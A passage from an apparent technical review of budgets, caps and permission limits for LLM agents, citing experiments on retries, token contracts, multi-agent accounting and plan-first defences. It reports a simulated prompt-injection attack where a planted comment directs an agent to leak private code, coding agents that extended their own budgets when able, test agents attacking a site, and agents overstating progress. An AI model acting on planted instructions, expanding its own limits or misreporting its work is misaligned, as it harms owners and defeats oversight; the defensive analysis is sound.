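| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | $10.00 | $8.40 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 20% | $4.00 | $2.40 |
| 3 | 400 | 40 | 10% | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| 4 | 360 | 11 | 3% | $0.60 | −$1.00 |

The agent should stop after three attempts. By then it has succeeded in 64 percent of runs, and a fourth attempt would raise this only to 65 percent.

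The company has to estimate each attempt's chance of success from the runs in which all earlier attempts failed. If it divided all 651 successes by all 2,260 attempts, it would get 29 percent, and a fourth attempt would seem to gain about $4. Macedo recommends tracking the cost per accepted change, which is total spending divided by the number of changes that pass verification. This average can mislead in the same way. Excluding damage, it is about $3.50 here, but each success on the fourth attempt cost about $33.

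The third attempt's success rate, as estimated from the logs, has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate may be below the 8 percent it needs. The fourth attempt's rate is clearly below what it needs. The logs also contain no data on attempts that an earlier cap ruled out, so a company has to allow longer runs occasionally to find out whether its cap is too low.

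Stopping at the first attempt that isn't worth its cost is right only if later attempts are no better. If the fourth attempt usually revealed enough about the bug to give the fifth a 40 percent chance of success, the two together would have an expected gain of about $5.20, so the fourth would be worth making. Such cases do occur, as with the agent that jumped to 55 percent after eight poor attempts at preparing training data.

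The cap depends on the cost of checking and the possible damage. If a developer spends $2 of time checking each attempt, the attempt costs $3.60 and needs an 18 percent chance of success, so the cap falls to two. If the possible damage is $1,000 instead of $30, an attempt costs $21 and isn't worth making even if it is certain to succeed.

Bhati gives a general formula for this kind of calculation under the name "agentic autonomy budget". From the plans that satisfy all mandatory security and policy rules, the organisation chooses the plan *p* that maximises

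E[*V*(*p*)] − *λC*(*p*) − *μ*E[*L*(*p*)] − *νH*(*p*)

E is the expected value. *V* is the value of the changes that pass every required check, *C* is money and computation, *L* is the loss from failures, and *H* is human attention. The organisation sets the weights *λ*, *μ* and *ν* according to how much each matters. In the retry example, *λ* and *μ* are 1 and no attempt uses human attention. An organisation that doubled the weight on losses would count each attempt as $2.20, require an 11 percent chance of success and stop after two attempts.

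Bhati proposed the formula but didn't test it in an experiment. It uses average losses, so a guaranteed loss of $1 counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million. An organisation that couldn't survive the larger loss also needs a hard limit, because otherwise a valuable enough task would justify the risk.

### Budgets known in advance

An agent can use a budget better if it knows the amount from the start. Computer scientists distinguish contract algorithms, which receive their running time in advance and may return something useless if stopped sooner, from interruptible algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return their best result so far. For example, a coding agent with an hour could start redesigning session storage and have nothing that works after 50 minutes, while an interruptible agent would keep a working version throughout.

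In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to build an interruptible system from a contract algorithm (described in Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, 2024). The system runs the algorithm repeatedly, doubling the time on each run (1 minute, then 2, 4, 8 and so on). If someone interrupts it, it returns the result of its longest completed run.

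The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. The 8-minute run ends at minute 15, so an interruption just before then leaves only the result of the 4-minute run, and the total time used is nearly 15/4, or 3.75, times the length of that run. Just before minute 31, the longest completed run is 8 minutes, and the ratio is nearly 3.875. The ratio approaches 4 with later runs but never exceeds it.

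Other growth rates have a higher worst-case factor than doubling. If each run is *r* times as long as the one before, the factor approaches *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4 when *r* is 2 and 4.5 when *r* is 1.5 or 3. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) cites a proof that no schedule can achieve a factor below 4 when one processor works on one problem.

Predicting when the interruption will come can reduce the loss. If the system times its runs so that one finishes exactly at the predicted moment, that run takes half the elapsed time and the factor is 2. The schedule still guarantees a factor of 4 if the forecast is wrong. But Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an interruption even slightly before the predicted time raises the factor to about 4. When the forecast assigns probabilities to a range of times, the best factor a system can guarantee on average is about 2.77,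 and its performance declines more gradually as the forecast gets worse.

An agent that starts over on each run could therefore need up to four times as long to reach the same result if nobody tells it when it must stop. An agent that reuses its earlier work loses less time. Extending a time limit also adds repeated work. If an operator raises the limit from 10 minutes to 20, 30 and then 40, and the agent starts over each time, it needs 100 minutes in total to complete a 40-minute run. If the operator doubles the limit each time, from 10 minutes to 20 and then 40, the total is 70 minutes.

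### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies the idea of a contract algorithm to language-model agents. It cites a team whose research system had no budget and no stopping condition. Two of the system's four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

A contract in their framework has seven parts: the input, the required output, the tools the agent may use, the resource limits, the time limit, the criteria for success, and the conditions that end the run whether or not it has succeeded. The resource limits can include tokens, rounds, searches and money, and the run ends as soon as the agent reaches any of them. A contract ends as fulfilled if the work meets the criteria in time, violated if the agent breaks a limit first, expired if time runs out, or terminated if someone cancels it.

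An agent that delegates work issues smaller contracts to its sub-agents. Ye and Tan give three ways to divide the budget:

- **Proportional.** Each sub-agent's share depends on the estimated difficulty of its task.
- **Equal.** Every sub-agent gets the same share, which is useful when nobody can estimate the difficulty.
- **Negotiated.** Sub-agents request amounts, and a coordinator decides, with a cap on each request.

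The parent typically keeps 10 to 15 percent of its budget in reserve, and any tokens a sub-agent leaves unused return to that reserve. For example, if the parent has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10,000, it can divide the rest among three sub-agents in proportion to difficulty. With difficulties of 3, 2 and 1, they get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first finishes after using 25,000, its other 20,000 go back to the reserve, and the parent can give up to 30,000 to a sub-agent that runs short.

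In one experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed solutions to 70 programming problems. With a contract, they had at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds, compared with no token limit and up to six rounds without one. The contract reduced average token use by 90 percent, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, a difference of five problems that could be due to chance.

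The average contracted run used only 7 percent of its token budget, so the token cap cannot explain most of the saving. The lower cap on rounds and the notices showing agents how much they had used probably contributed more. A few very long runs also raised the average for agents without contracts.

In another experiment, three agents researched and reported on 50 topics. Ye and Tan report zero violations, meaning that the agents' shares of the budget never added up to more than the total. One agent still exceeded its share, using 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it. The system gets a model call's token count only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not cut short the current one.

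A harness can reduce such overruns by limiting the length of each response and refusing any call that could exceed the remaining budget. If 5,000 tokens remain and a call could use 8,000, the harness doesn't start the call. This is a form of what Foster calls anticipatory enforcement, which intervenes before the agent has used up its budget.

### Separate caps and named endings

A single cap lets an agent use its whole budget on one kind of re-decision. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three separate caps. A conventional search program plans which tools to call, and a language model carries out the plan and adds supporting steps where needed. Each search can examine at most 2,048 possible states, each addition to the plan can contain at most four actions, and the model can make at most 32 decisions before it has to reply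 to the user. A long search therefore can't use up the decisions the model needs to act.

However, the cap applies to each search separately. If every one of the 32 decisions led to another search, the system could run 33 searches and examine about 67,600 states in one turn. Similarly, if each round of a ten-round loop starts another ten-round loop, the inner work can run 100 times. Macedo's tool for writing loop specifications therefore limits the product of the nested loops' round counts and forbids an inner loop from starting the loop that called it.

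Shrestha and colleagues also separate two reasons for ending a search without a plan. If the program has examined every reachable state, it reports that no plan exists. If it reaches the cap first, it reports only that it reached a limit, which gives an agent no grounds for telling the user that the task is impossible. Even a report that no plan exists depends on the tool descriptions, since the program can't use a capability that nobody listed. Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure how often each result occurs.

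Macedo extends this to whole tasks by giving every way of ending a name:

| End state | In the logout case |
|---|---|
| Success | The required tests pass |
| No-op | The logout already works, so there is nothing to do |
| Blocked | The agent needs a password it doesn't have |
| Stalled | Several rounds have brought no progress |
| Exhausted | The agent has used its budget |

A run that exhausts its budget never counts as a success. Separate names for end states also help the company decide what to do next. A blocked run needs a permission or an answer, while giving a stalled run more tokens may only prolong it. Macedo found that 74 percent of the 50 loop specifications in a public catalogue named their end states. He classified them himself, and the catalogue isn't a random sample of what people use.

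### Paying for access by the minute

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which puts a budget on the permissions an agent holds and how long it holds them. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions that don't count against the budget. It can borrow others from a range that its owner approved in advance. A ceiling forbids certain permissions and combinations, however much of the budget is left.

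The price per minute is

*s* × (the sum of *h* × *w* over all borrowed permissions)

- *w* is the power of a permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- *h* starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, so repeated requests become more expensive. The effect fades over time.
- *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or contact the outside world. With one of the three, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third.

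Every permission the agent borrows expires. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, read permissions last 60 minutes and write permissions last 20. The agent can also return a permission early to conserve its budget, which refills steadily up to a maximum. If the budget reaches zero, the system withdraws every permission the agent has borrowed.

In the example, an agent repairs a public project. Its baseline already includes comments that anyone can write, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because write access adds a way to change the outside world. The agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six more at 14 units a minute, because its recent request has raised *h*. It uses 93 units in total. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

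Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a planted comment directs the agent to collect private code and publish it. The budget limited the agent to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each, and the ceiling kept it from publishing the code. The ceiling still applied after the agent lost access to the private code, because what it had read was still in its context. The ceiling would therefore also block an agent with a legitimate reason to move private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception.

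The design guarantees a limit on exposure, which is power multiplied by time. With an opening budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, no agent can use more than 900 units in an hour without a grant from its owner. But leaking a file takes seconds and may use little of the budget, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval every time. An attacker could also deliberately use up the budget and stop legitimate work. The figures come from a simulation and were chosen to illustrate the design. Nobody has yet tested whether agents choose permissions that use less of the budget when they can see how much each one uses.

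### Where to put the meter and who can extend the budget

A budget tracked in the agent's own notes relies on the model to keep count. The harness can count model calls, tokens and rounds reliably, but it may miss what happens inside a tool. If the agent writes a script that sends 1,000 emails and runs it with one command, the harness records one tool call, while the mail server can count all 1,000 emails. A cap on outside effects is therefore safest at the service where they occur, or at the system that issues access to that service.

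Parkinson and colleagues put their meter in the system that issues credentials, such as temporary access keys. The agent can see its balance but can't change it. This works only if every route to the outside passes through that system. A tool with its own stored password would let the agent bypass the meter.

The agent shouldn't be able to extend its own budget, since the coding agents that could do so usually did. In elastic least privilege, requests that exceed the budget go to the owner. The system combines related requests, so in the simulated attack the owner sees one unusual request for 22 private projects instead of 22 separate prompts. Parkinson and colleagues recommend taking the explanation of the request from the system's records rather than from the agent, which an attacker may have influenced. If the owner agrees, the added credit covers only the approved permissions in that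 task and then expires.

If an agent needs the same extension in most of its tasks, its baseline is probably too small, and the owner can make the permission permanent after a review. The review is necessary because frequent use shows only that the agent needs the permission, not that it can safely hold it all the time.

### Budgets for groups of agents

Ten agents with $5 each can spend $50. If each can start more agents with new budgets, the total has no limit, so each sub-agent's budget has to come out of its parent's.

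*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule bounds the spending of a whole tree of agents. An agent without sub-agents stays within its own budget. A parent's budget must cover its own costs plus the full budgets of its sub-agents, so if each sub-agent and everything below it together stay within that sub-agent's budget, the parent and everything below it stay within the parent's. The same argument applies at each level up to the top agent. Retries don't break the rule if they draw on the same budget.

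The proof assumes an accurate record of usage, which is harder to keep when agents work at the same time. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and tests ways to keep three simultaneous sub-agents within one shared budget. Each sub-agent estimated that its model call would use up to 31 units, and the three calls used 69 in total. If the budget is 60 and all three check the balance before any usage is deducted, each finds enough for its own call, but together they exceed the budget by 9.

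Dividing the money beforehand prevents this, but in the experiment a budget of 60 gave each of the three sub-agents 20, which was too little to start, so none ran. With 33 each, all three finished. As a compromise, a shared account could reserve 31 for each call before it starts. The second call would wait until the first had finished and released what it didn't use, so two of the three calls could run on a budget of 60.

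Lost messages can also cause the same units to be spent twice. Suppose a parent gives 40 units to a sub-agent and hears nothing back. It assumes the sub-agent failed, takes the 40 back and gives them to another. If the first was only slow, both may spend them. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection*'s rule about shares doesn't prevent this, because each allocation looked valid when the parent made it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps a ledger in which every unit is available, in transit, reserved, quarantined, committed or forfeited, and the six amounts always add up to the total issued. Units whose fate is uncertain are quarantined, so the parent can't give the 40 to another agent while the first might still spend them.

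A group of agents can also exceed its risk limit even when every agent stays within its own. If 100 agents are each allowed to risk $1,000 and the same misleading message reaches them all, the company could lose $100,000 at once. In a controlled study, Mohammadi found that checks on individual actions let a group exceed its risk limit by up to 48 times. A single account for the whole group kept it within the limit whenever the charges to that account were correct.

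The group's work may also continue after individual agents stop. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Each agent had its own token budget and ended when it ran out, but One Useful Thing reports that their joint effort continued beyond any one agent's run. A group cap therefore has to count all work on the shared task, whichever agent does it. Parkinson and colleagues charge all sub-agents to the owner's account, and sub-agents also inherit their parent's history of sensitive data and untrusted input, so creating a new agent neither adds to the budget nor clears that history.

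One agent can use up a shared budget and leave the others with nothing, so a group needs a cap on each agent as well as on the total.

### When the budget runs out

Besides choosing an approach that uses less of its budget, an agent nearing its limit can lower its quality target or ask for a larger budget, as Foster suggests. Stopping the agent abruptly can destroy what it has learned about the task, so the harness should save that knowledge before stopping it.

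Saving and reporting use resources too, so the harness has to keep part of the budget for them. Ye and Tan suggest a warning when an agent has used 80 percent of any limit. The logout agent, with a budget of 50,000 tokens, would then have 10,000 left to finish its current step and write a report. The harness should also check the budget before the agent begins a group of changes that belong together, because a half-converted database may be worse than either the old version or the new one.

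In the logout case, an orderly ending would go like this:

1. The harness saves the agent's notes, its current patch and the last version that passed the most tests.
2. It withdraws any borrowed permissions and stops sub-agents and background programs, which might otherwise keep running.
3. It marks the run as exhausted, not as successful or impossible.
4. The agent reports which causes it has ruled out, what it changed, which tests still fail and what it would try next.
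5. The developer decides whether to grant more, take over the repair or drop it.

The harness should add its own test results and record of outside actions to the report, because the agent may describe its progress too favourably.

A good handover also reduces how large the budget should be. In the retry example, a failed run was worth nothing. Suppose instead that the saved work and the report are worth $5 to the developer after any failure. Success on another attempt then adds only $15, not $20. The attempt still costs $1.60, so it needs a nearly 11 percent chance of success instead of 8. The third attempt, at 10 percent, is no longer worth making, and the agent should hand over after two.

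## What the limits cost in task performance

The retry example shows how to calculate what a limit costs. If the company caps the agent at three attempts instead of four, it loses 11 repairs worth $20 each, or $220. It also avoids 360 fourth attempts, which would have cost $360 to run and caused $216 in expected damage. Even if a developer spends $10 worth of time on each of the 11 repairs, the company is $246 better off. Experiments on agents usually measure only some of these amounts.

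### Costs and savings

A limit can leave a task unfinished, as when the logout agent runs out of steps before it finds the cache. It can also lower the quality of finished work. An agent short of tokens may submit a patch that passes the test but fails on phones. Limits also take up people's time, because when an agent hands over a task, someone has to read what it did and decide what to do next.

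Limits reduce computation and harm. A limit can even raise the success rate, since an agent whose revisions often do damage does better if it stops revising. A fair comparison requires running the same model with and without the limit, counting all the resources each version uses, and recording harm as well as success.

### Showing the agent its budget

The cost of a limit depends partly on whether the agent knows about it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this mainly with agents that research questions on the web. The agents could run searches and open pages, with a separate cap on each. Some also had a "budget tracker", which has two parts:

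1. At the start, the agent receives rules for each budget level. With at least 70 percent left, it should try three to five varied searches at once. Between 30 and 70 percent, it should run two or three more precise ones, and between 10 and 30 percent a single focused one. Below 10 percent, it should use a tool only if it has to.
2. After every tool result, the harness adds a note of how much the agent has used and how much remains.

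Liu and colleagues later tested the tracker on customer-service tasks and on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with a single cap on all tool calls. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly.

| Task and model | Cap on tool calls | Budget not shown | Budget shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| The same | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
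| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| The same | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| The same | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| The same | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

In customer service, cutting the cap from 30 calls to 10 lowered the score of an agent that couldn't see its budget by 11.2 points. Showing the agent its budget recovered 7.7 of those points. In software repair with a cap of 50, both versions made about 46 calls and cost about 19 cents per task, but the solve rate was 18.6 points higher for the agent that could see its budget. Much of the loss under that cap therefore came from poor use of the calls rather than a shortage of them.

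Ramp's coding agents ignored a running count of their tokens, so a count alone may not be enough. Liu and colleagues also gave their agents rules for acting on the count, and planning in tool calls may be easier for a model than planning in tokens. Neither experiment shows why the results differed.

**Success, continue or pivot.** Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. The model marks each condition as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify, and then makes one of three decisions:

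- *Success*, if the answer satisfies every condition.
- *Continue*, if a few conditions remain unverified, the approach looks sound and enough budget remains to correct it.
- *Pivot*, if the approach has a basic flaw, repeated searches have found nothing, or too little budget remains to rescue the current plan.

After each decision to continue or pivot, the model summarizes its findings so the next attempt doesn't repeat the same searches. Even after a success, BATS starts another attempt with the remaining budget. When either tool reaches its cap, a model picks the best of the verified answers.

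With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 100 uses per tool, BATS answered 24.6 percent of the web research questions correctly, compared with 12.6 percent for the ordinary agent. But BATS used far more of the same cap, and it cost about $1.10 per question, compared with about 10 cents for the ordinary agent. A version of BATS that stopped at its first success scored 18.7 percent, or 15.4 percent without the checking step.

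Repeated sampling is a fairer comparison for BATS because it also involves extra spending. On a set of Chinese web questions, the version of BATS that stopped early scored 37 percent at about 23 cents per question. Running an ordinary agent several times and taking the most common answer gave a similar score but cost more than twice as much.

### When extra attempts repay their tokens

Limits on revision and repeated attempts reduce performance little if the extra work achieves little. In the student workshop paper *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) measured how much this extra work achieves for several methods with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were answering questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia (HotPotQA), checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

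The simplest method was a single pass through the task. Later revision added one review of the finished run, with no new tool calls. Two sampling methods each ran the agent three times; one took a vote on the results and the other had a model combine them. Self-correction, based on Reflexion, allowed up to seven attempts with a critique after each.

The number after each accuracy in the table is how many extra tokens were used per additional correct answer, compared with a single pass. It is calculated from Simhadri's averages.

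| Method | Wikipedia questions | Claim checking | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 38.3% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| Later revision | 39.2% (360,000) | 63.7% (170,000) | 85.9% (10,000) |
| Three runs, vote | 44.4% (310,000) | 63.3% (660,000) | 79.2% (220,000) |
| Three runs, combined | 42.8% (590,000) | 66.7% (260,000) | 87.7% (85,000) |
| Self-correction | 46.0% (490,000) | 78.4% (94,000) | 84.7% (22,000) |

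In mathematics, where a review can catch a slip in the reasoning, later revision used few tokens for each additional correct answer. Combining three runs scored 1.8 points higher than later revision, but used about 510,000 tokens for each correct answer it added beyond that. On the Wikipedia tasks, later revision gained at most 1.5 points, which could be chance. Simhadri suggests that errors there often come from the search, so a review has no better evidence to work with, and a repeated run tends to find the same pages.

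The figures for self-correction are too favourable because Simhadri's program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, which a real harness can't do. The agent therefore couldn't change a correct answer to a wrong one or use tokens rechecking it.

The methods also had unequal budgets, using 1.3 to 5.3 times as many tokens as a single pass. Simhadri drew the curves of accuracy against budget afterwards by sorting the tasks from fewest tokens used to most, an order that nobody would know in advance.

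On average, self-correction uses as many tokens on 100 Wikipedia questions as single passes use on 508. Self-correction would answer 46 correctly, and the single passes about 195. A company with a long queue of similar questions should therefore allow one pass each. If it has only 100 questions, single passes would answer 38 correctly, and the company has to decide whether eight more correct answers are worth about 3.7 million more tokens. Single passes also produced the most correct answers per token on the other two benchmarks.

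### Fixed workflows

A developer can go further than a cap and remove decisions about the plan altogether. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, did this for customs codes, which determine the duty on an imported product. Every product description goes through the same six stages:

1. A model extracts the material, form, function and other attributes.
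2. A search program finds about 40 possible four-digit headings.
3. A model narrows them to about ten.
4. A model reads the legal notes on those headings and keeps three.
5. A model chooses the six-digit subheading.
6. A model ranks the final codes and quotes the notes that support them.

The model can reconsider a candidate within a stage, for example when a legal note excludes it, but it can't change the order of the stages or plan a new search. These limits suit customs work because the tariff prescribes the path from chapter to heading to subheading.

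The workflow chose the benchmark's four-digit heading for 75.0 percent of 632 products and its six-digit code for 64.2 percent. Of the 158 errors at four digits, 54 (8.5 percent of all products) occurred because an early stage missed or discarded the correct heading. An agent free to search again might have corrected some of these. In another 102 cases, the workflow kept the correct heading but ranked a different one first, which was an error of judgment rather than a missing search.

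These figures don't show whether the fixed path raised or lowered accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues ran no self-planning agent on the same model. The best earlier agent result they cite on this benchmark is 46.8 percent, but that was for ten-digit codes, which are harder to get right. They give no cost figures.

The benchmark's labels add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues had an expert review the 226 six-digit disagreements, with help from another language model. The expert favoured the workflow in 96 cases and the benchmark in 34, judged 83 debatable, and attributed 13 to faulty data. Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct would raise accuracy to about 81.5 percent, but the paper reports 85.8. The review also covered only disagreements, so it would have missed any cases where the workflow and the benchmark agreed but were both wrong.

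### Plans made before the agent reads outside data

A plan-then-execute agent writes a complete, fixed plan for each task from the user's request before its tools bring in outside text. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) explains that this protects against prompt injection, because instructions planted in a web page arrive too late to change the plan.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) also argues that deciding at every step uses more tokens and time than planning first, and lets early mistakes compound. In a working system, however, planning first was slower.

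That system is Baya, which Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built for tasks on websites and describe in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. A model writes a program using a catalogue of the site's operations, then tests the program on simulated data before it runs on the live site. Data from the live site can fill in values or select an existing branch of the program, but can't add new operations. If the program fails, the model may repair it, but receives only a restricted error report.

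| | Baya | Step by step, with browser and site interface | Step by step, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Successful attacks | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |

The more restricted agent completed more tasks here, but not necessarily because of the restriction. Access to a site interface alone accounts for about half of Baya's lead over the browser-only agent. Baya also had site-specific guidance, a chance to test its program, and nearly four times as long per task as its closer rival. Chow and colleagues had to build each website's interface by hand, and the table doesn't include that time.

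The tasks also suited a fixed plan. An earlier analysis of the benchmark, which Chow and colleagues cite, found no task whose steps depend on instructions in the content. A request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says" must fail under this design, because the plan can't contain steps that appear only in the email. The attack figures also don't cover every kind of manipulation. A seller's planted text might still lead Baya to buy a counterfeit, since buying something was already part of the plan.

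A similar design from 2025, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. One receives only trusted instructions and writes the program, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and can block forbidden uses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the drop in task success in CaMeL's original tests as comparatively modest, but reports a larger one in groups of agents that manage industrial equipment. Across five models, giving each agent CaMeL's protection lowered task success by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

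Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a tool result showed that the task needed another step, and the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The main agent's program continued as if it had the requested data, and a user might not notice the resulting loss of quality.

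On a separate set of tasks with planted attacks, the protection reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another. A version that passes such text through a separate channel stopped them, but lowered task success on the equipment tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

The benefit varied even more than the loss in task performance. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent, but no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without the protection. Suppose a completed task is worth $20 and one task in 100 contains an attack. At the average loss of 21.6 points in task completion, protection costs $4.32 per task, so it is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about $3,400 of damage. For the two strongest models, the cost falls to $2.68, but the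 protection stops so few attacks that each would have to do more than about $36,000 of damage to justify it.

This calculation combines losses from one benchmark with attacks from another. It also assumes that attackers use only the attacks in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have broken through every leading model in large-scale tests. If attacks on unprotected agents succeeded more often, both thresholds would be lower.

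### Which comparisons are fair

| Comparison | Same model | Similar running cost | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with and without the budget tracker, cap of 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| BATS and an ordinary agent, cap of 100 | Yes | No, about 11 times higher | No |
| Self-correction and a single pass | Yes | No, 1.5 to 5.3 times higher | No |
| Tariff workflow and earlier agents | No | Unknown | No |
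| Baya and step-by-step agents | Yes | No, at least 3.8 times as long | Yes, attacks |
| Agents with and without CaMeL | Yes | Unknown | Yes, attacks |

The coding comparison is the cleanest test of whether information about a budget helps. But it doesn't measure harm, and an agent that rushes to finish before reaching its cap might take more risks. The CaMeL comparison is the most useful for judging a restriction on plans, because it measures both how much task performance the agents lost and what the protection prevented.

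If the agent can't see the cap, an experimenter can measure how any cap would affect task performance from one set of runs without a limit, by checking which runs the cap would have ended and which of those later succeeded. An agent that sees its budget changes its behaviour, so the experimenter has to run it again at every cap.

### Do limits matter more on longer tasks?

The usual argument for tighter limits on long tasks is that errors accumulate and failed runs become expensive. Simhadri's records of self-correction seem to support this. The table divides 500 tasks of each kind into fifths by the number of tokens they used.

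| Tasks by token use | Wikipedia questions: tokens | Correct | Claim checking: tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1,753–8,917 | 71% | 1,128–3,199 | 100% |
| Second | 8,942–16,135 | 57% | 3,210–4,536 | 100% |
| Third | 16,209–34,137 | 43% | 4,538–6,375 | 97% |
| Fourth | 34,231–102,973 | 28% | 6,434–21,036 | 76% |
| Highest fifth | 103,003–197,386 | 12% | 21,115–111,470 | 30% |

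The 20% of Wikipedia questions that used the most tokens accounted for at least half of the total and produced only 12 correct answers. A cap of about 62,750 tokens would have cut off 150 runs, 24 of which later succeeded, and saved at least a quarter of the tokens. Two questions that no other method solved took about 130,000 tokens and all seven attempts, so this cap would have lost both.

Long runs didn't necessarily fail because they were long. Self-correction stopped at the first correct answer, so a run could become long only if the agent's earlier attempts had failed. The tasks with long runs were also harder. On the quarter of Wikipedia questions with the longest runs, a single pass was right only 1.6 percent of the time. A cap limits how long the agent works on such a task before failing, but doesn't make the task easier.

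In other settings, a cap mostly ends runs that would have succeeded. Without the budget tracker, Liu and colleagues' coding agent had these results on the same 500 repairs:

| Cap on tool calls | Repairs solved | Average calls | Cost per task | Cost per solved repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 184 | 46.0 | 18.5 cents | 50 cents |
| 60 | 266 | 50.7 | 20.4 cents | 38 cents |
| 70 | 315 | 53.6 | 21.6 cents | 34 cents |

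With a cap of 50 calls, the agent completed 131 fewer repairs than with a cap of 70, and the whole set cost only about $15 less. Each successful repair cost more under the lower cap, because most of the money for the unfinished repairs had already been spent when the harness stopped the agent. If a developer needed 15 minutes to take over each unsolved repair, the lower cap would add nearly 33 hours of human work. Success was still rising at 70 calls, so a higher cap might also have been worthwhile.

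Web research with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the opposite result. The agent ran out of searches on 43 percent of the questions with a cap of 30 and on 3 percent with a cap of 100, but raising the cap increased accuracy only from 9.0 to 10.0 percent. The lower cap therefore lost about one correct answer for every 40 questions on which the agent ran out of searches.

A badly chosen limit, whether too high or too low, wastes more on a long task than on a short one. But the evidence doesn't support tightening limits simply because a task is long. None of these experiments varied a task's length while keeping its difficulty the same, and all the runs were much shorter than the multimillion-token programming tasks that some agents now attempt.

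A limit based on signs of progress may work better than one based on a count. Simhadri examined the most expensive quarter of the self-correction runs in each set of Wikipedia tasks. Of the 214 that failed, 162 had become stuck on the same answer, compared with none of the 36 that succeeded. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an agent can't succeed while it keeps repeating a wrong answer. The labels also describe whole runs, whereas a harness has to decide partway through whether to stop the agent. Before adopting a rule such as "stop after three identical answers", an operator should check recorded runs for agents that gave the same answer three times and then found the right one.
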